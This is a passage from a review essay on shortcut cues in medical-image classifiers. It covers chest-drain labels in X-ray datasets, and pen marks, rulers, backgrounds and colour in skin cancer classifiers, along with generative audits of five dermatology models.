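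Kumar and colleagues then added generated images to the training data, and the retrained classifier correctly labelled the edited images as having no devices. Its accuracy on real images rose from 86% to 88% for devices and from 80% to 88% for effusion, which suggests that it had learned something useful about the disease. Its success on the edited images is weaker evidence, because a classifier trained on a generator's output may learn to recognise traces of the generator.

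If a drain detector responds to disease, edits guided by it can go wrong in two ways. Its output may stay positive after the tube is gone, so the generator also removes fluid or air until the output turns negative. A diagnostic classifier's score would then fall because the image shows less disease, and researchers would overestimate the classifier's reliance on the drain. Alternatively, a small change to the lung may turn the detector's output negative before the tube is gone. Weng and colleagues observed that guidance fades once the guide's prediction has changed, even if the edit is incomplete. The tube could therefore stay visible, and researchers would underestimate the classifier's reliance on it.

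Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the guide only on patients with a collapsed lung, so that the presence of a collapse could not help it detect drains. It could still use the size of the collapse, fluid around the lung or other tubes.

The generator can make the same associations even without a guide. When Kumar and colleagues used theirs to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but kept tubes and heart-monitoring stickers. When they used it to remove pleural effusion from an image of a patient with both conditions, the pacemaker stayed. A researcher who used the heart edit to test a diagnostic classifier would not know whether its score fell because the heart had changed or because the pacemaker was gone.

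### Wrong drain labels

All these tests require knowing which patients have a drain, which the public datasets do not record reliably. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) report that two of them, who had no medical background, labelled drains by eye in 3,543 NIH images. A detector trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.896 on a radiologist's held-out labels, so the non-expert labels seem good. But all the images they labelled came from patients with pneumothorax.

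For the other patients, researchers have used predicted drain labels. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained a detector on those images and applied it to the NIH patients without pneumothorax. With these labels, five of six networks that match images to text did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen and colleagues used the same labels in their MedCLIP study. They looked at five images and found drains in three labelled "no drain", all from patients without pneumothorax.

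Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, especially if the researchers picked images that stood out. The totals suggest that the detector also marked drains that weren't there. In the MedCLIP test set, 46% of the patients without pneumothorax are labeled as having a drain, compared with 13% in the Munich set, where people had checked for tubes. The hospitals treat different patients, but 46% looks too high. The detector was trained only on X-rays of collapsed lungs, so it had no examples with neither a drain nor a pneumothorax.

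An extreme case shows how such errors affect a subgroup test. Suppose a network gives every image with a drain a score of 0.9 and every other image 0.1. If the drain labels are correct, its AUC is 0.5 both among patients with drains and among those without, because all scores within each group are tied. Now suppose 20% of the negatives in each group have the wrong drain label, while the positives' drain labels are all correct.

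| Group according to the labels | Calculation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.6 |
| No drain | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.4 |

The errors create a gap of 0.2 where correct labels would show none. In the "drain" group, the mislabelled negatives have no drain, so they rank below the positives and make the network look better. In the "no drain" group, the mislabelled negatives have a drain, so they rank above the positives and make the network look worse. These errors could explain some of MedCLIP's gap of 0.028.

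Wrong labels would also weaken the FastDiME results for drains. Weng and colleagues, too, labelled the patients without pneumothorax using a detector trained on the NIH images of collapsed lungs. If some images labelled "drain" showed no drain, there was nothing to remove from them, which would help explain the average fall of only 0.04. The pacemaker labels would not have this problem because people had added them by hand.

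Weng and colleagues reduced the errors by favouring images for which the detector was very confident. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a similar approach for CheXpert. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers kept only images whose scores passed the cutoffs for the top or bottom tenth of the validation images. This probably removes many errors, but it also favours obvious drains, so the results may not apply to thin or partly hidden ones.

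*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a detector that found every drain in a held-out part of the original NIH labels, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. But those test images also came from patients with pneumothorax, so they could not show how often the detector would be wrong about patients without it. To find out, someone would have to label drains by hand in a random sample of those patients.

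## Skin cancer classifiers, pen marks and rulers

Photographs of skin, like X-rays with chest drains, can show what a doctor already suspected. A surgeon may outline a worrying mole in violet ink, and a photographer may lay a ruler beside it to record its size. The first explanation is that classifiers label a lesion malignant because of the ink or the ruler. Direct tests confirm that both can change a classifier's diagnosis, but other experiments found usable cues in the surrounding skin, the colour of the photograph and the black box that researchers used to hide the lesion.

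Most of these classifiers are designed to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as ordinary moles. Many use dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows the deeper layers of the skin.

### The same moles with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions with and without marks from a gentian violet surgical pen, and also cropped the marked images to the lesion to remove the marks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

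| Version of the image | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, which is strong evidence that the classifier used the ink. The lesions were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the increase, and small changes in angle or lighting between two photographs are unlikely to have had such a large effect.

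The AUC fell much less because the ink raised the scores of melanomas too, which preserved most of the ranking. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUC would probably fall further.

The results on cropped images suggest that ink was only part of the cue. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, false alarms should have returned to about 17, but they fell to three. Something in the unmarked images must also have been causing false alarms. It could have been the surrounding skin, hair, dark corners, or the small size of the lesion in the frame, since cropping changes all of these together.

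Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in its melanoma training images. That is plausible, but they tested a finished product and did not vary its training data.

### Some rulers matter more than others

Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues later tested the same classifier by pasting various scale bars onto images of the lesions (*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*). Four of the bars significantly increased false alarms. With these four, the classifier correctly identified between 0% and 43.9% of benign moles, and with the worst bar it labelled every one a melanoma. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520.

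The other bars had no significant effect, so pasting alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Some property of particular bars must have mattered, perhaps their colour, thickness or position, so it is too broad to say that the classifier responds to rulers. Weng and colleagues tested rulers as a single category in their generated images, described with the chest drains, and so could not have shown a difference between types of ruler.

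### Hiding the lesion

If a classifier relies on things around a lesion, it should still work when the lesion is hidden. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues tested this in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), using 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

They blacked out the lesion in three ways. The mildest left its outline visible. The second covered the lesion with a rectangle fitted around it. The third enlarged that rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, which normally hides about 70% of the picture. They trained a separate network on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way.

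In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average training image. The table gives the AUCs from both studies.

| What is hidden | ISIC, real background | ISIC, average background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, real background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, average background |
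|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Lesion, but not its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Lesion and outline, fitted box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Lesion and outline, large box | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With the large box and the real background, the ISIC network kept more than half of its advantage over chance. As a check, the researchers trained and tested a network on all-black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

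Replacing the real backgrounds with average ones lowered the AUC for the large box from 0.711 to 0.598, so the real background had helped the network. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in another study. That comparison is weak because the dermatologists saw a different set of images.

The scores of 0.598 and, on the Atlas, 0.641 are still above chance. Since the lesions were covered and the backgrounds were identical, the images should have differed only in the box. The researchers centred each box on its lesion and enlarged it when the lesion needed more room, so a classifier could use the box to infer where the lesion was and whether it was unusually large. The box may account for a good part of the performance that seemed to come from background artifacts.

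A comparison of the networks' features supports the same conclusion. Bissoto and colleagues looked up which images each network represented most similarly, and found that networks trained on boxed images grouped lesions by size and position. Size is a real sign of melanoma, but it is unreliable in these collections because photographers did not use a consistent scale.

The skin around a lesion may also contain medical information. Bissoto and colleagues thought this unlikely because the standard checklists for melanoma do not use the surrounding skin. However, DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), cites later evidence that sun-damaged skin is more common around melanomas than around moles. Some of what the networks found outside the lesion could therefore have been a legitimate clue.

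### Seven artifacts with weak links

To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artifacts by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel used in dermoscopy, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Networks could detect all of them easily. In complete ISIC images, the AUC was 0.982 for rulers and 0.978 for ink. With 90% of the pixels covered, the AUCs were still 0.881 for rulers and 0.814 for ink.

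Yet none of the seven labelled artifacts correlated strongly with malignancy. The researchers suggest that a network might combine many weak cues, or that its main cue might be something they had not labelled, such as a subtle difference in equipment or procedure. Both explanations could be true, but they consider the unlabelled cue more likely.

The weak correlations are compatible with the pen experiment. Winkler and colleagues tested a classifier trained on a different, much larger set of images, in which ink may have predicted melanoma better. A rare artifact can also have a weak correlation across a whole collection but a large effect on the classifier's output for the few images that contain it.

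### Trying to remove the bias

The researchers then tried to stop a network from relying on the seven artifacts. They built "trap sets", in which the artifacts were strongly correlated with malignancy in the training images but the correlation was reversed in the test images. A network that relied on the artifacts would therefore test badly.

Their main remedy, Learning Not To Learn, attaches a small extra classifier for each artifact to the network's early layers. Each one learns to detect its artifact from the network's features. Training reverses the correction each one sends back to those layers, so the features become less useful for detecting artifacts while the main classifier continues to learn the diagnosis. The table shows the AUCs for ResNet18, a fairly small network on which the researchers tried every approach.

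| Training method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not reported |
| Learning Not To Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Learning Not To Learn improved performance somewhat on the Atlas, but performance on the trap test stayed close to chance. Replacing the background improved trap test performance more, although it can't remove hair, bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. The trap test reversed the correlations between several artifacts and the diagnosis at once, so the scores do not show which artifact caused the failure.

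*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports notable reductions in the effects of skin markings, rulers and differences between instruments, and the best method varied by problem. These methods target biases that researchers have already identified, so success with markings or rulers would not show that a classifier had stopped using other cues.

### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) used generated images to find out what raised or lowered the melanoma scores of five classifiers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did not start with a list of suspected cues. Three of the five researchers had carried out the COVID-19 audit. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

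| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic, with a later version approved in Europe | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Ordinary photographs |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Ordinary photographs |
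| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a competition winner | Dermoscopic images |

The team first tried three kinds of saliency map on SIIM-ISIC but learned little from them except that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion.

They then trained a generator for each classifier on each of two collections, 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Each generator takes an image and a target range for the classifier's score, such as 0.9 to 1, and learns to reduce the following total:

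unrealistic appearance + distance from the target score + 3 × failure to recover the original

The last term discourages unnecessary changes, as in CycleGAN, and had a weight of 100 in the method's original version. The team lowered the weight until they could see the changes. This made the images easier to describe but may have favoured cues that people notice.

For every original image, the generator made one version that the classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. The researchers compared these two with each other, not with the original, so that any flaw the generator added to both would not be mistaken for a cue.

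The new version of the method also measures realism differently, by comparing a generated "malignant" image with real images of all kinds. The earlier version compared it with real images that the classifier scored as malignant, which encouraged the generator to copy anything common in those images, even if the classifier ignored it.

To test this change, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary images, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. Because the classifier had been trained without the dot, it was unlikely to use it. The old method still altered the dot, but the new one did not. The networks that redrew X-rays in the COVID-19 audit were trained without this safeguard.

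Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined the pairs without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded the differences, at first in their own words. After each had examined 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a list of standard terms, though the dermatologists could still add new ones.

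The analysis covered 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs. The team kept an original image only if the generated pairs passed the quality checks for all five classifiers. This made the classifiers easier to compare but excluded images that any of the generators handled badly.

### What the dermatologists saw

The classifiers used several signs that dermatologists accept, along with properties of doubtful value.

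| Difference between the images | Direction of the effect | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma | Accepted sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Toward melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Toward melanoma, especially for SIIM-ISIC | Accepted sign |
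| Redness in the lesion | Varied | Ambiguous, as it also occurs in benign lesions |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Varied | Doubtful, but may reflect sun damage |
| Hair | Usually toward benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes toward melanoma in photographs | Doubtful, but may reveal the part of the body |
| More prominent skin grooves | Toward benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful, but may reflect age or body part |
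| Darker surrounding skin | Toward melanoma in photographs | Doubtful, with several possible causes |
| Pinker image | Varied | Almost certainly a product of lighting or processing |

The classifiers were most alike in how they responded to the lesion itself. The dermatologists noted a difference in the lesion's darkness in most pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier. Responses to the background varied much more, and the same brown spots or pink tint could raise one classifier's score and lower another's. A cue that affects one skin cancer classifier may therefore affect another differently.

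Four of the classifiers generally agreed with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant. ModelDerm agreed with them less often than chance on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior researchers, suggests that a classifier might have learned to associate hair with melanoma because its training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some results for ordinary photographs, but hair usually had the opposite effect in dermoscopic images.

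### Putting the cue back into words

The generators could alter a cue that had no name, but dermatologists still had to name it, which is the method's weak point. "Darker surrounding skin" covered at least three changes. Sometimes the skin darkened just around the lesion, which made the lesion look larger, and other times a shadow deepened or all the skin darkened. A classifier could respond to one of these changes and not the others.

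As one of several checks, two people wrote the descriptions independently. DeGrave reports that their differences rarely led to conflicting conclusions about whether a property mattered or in which direction. This makes careless or idiosyncratic descriptions less likely, but both people had learned to see skin in the same medical terms, so they could have missed the same things.

DeGrave and colleagues also retrained a generator for Scanoma, and its images still varied in the same main properties, so the cues in the images were not just accidents of one training run.

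The researchers tested the pink tint most directly, by shifting the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images by a controlled amount and rerunning the classifiers. Making an image pinker lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the generated pairs. The dermatologists had recorded the tint as a property of the background skin, but the test changed the colour of the whole image, including the lesion. The result supports the team's view that the cue was overall colour balance, although it can't show how much the background tint alone contributed.

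The same test shows that how often dermatologists note a feature is a poor measure of its importance to a classifier. They noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose average score fell by up to 0.17. How often they note a feature also depends on what the generator can draw and what they can see.

A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. DeGrave reports that the results varied considerably with how the team changed the brightness, so they could not separate the effects of skin tone and lighting. Either effect could harm patients with dark skin, but the two need different remedies. For hair, pigment networks and most other properties, the researchers had no reliable way to change one property at a time, so the evidence comes from the generated pairs.

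DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human concepts may miss patterns peculiar to these networks, and that the method gives little information about features that rarely appear in the images, such as patches. The second limitation matters for pen marks and rulers, which were not among the ten most prominent differences for either type of image. If few of the original images contained ink, the generators had little opportunity to add or remove it convincingly.

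The audit adds to the list of cues that skin cancer classifiers may use. It also examined different classifiers from the one in the pen experiment, so it does not overturn the finding that ink can cause false alarms. Running the five audited classifiers on Winkler and colleagues' paired photographs would show whether ink affects them too.
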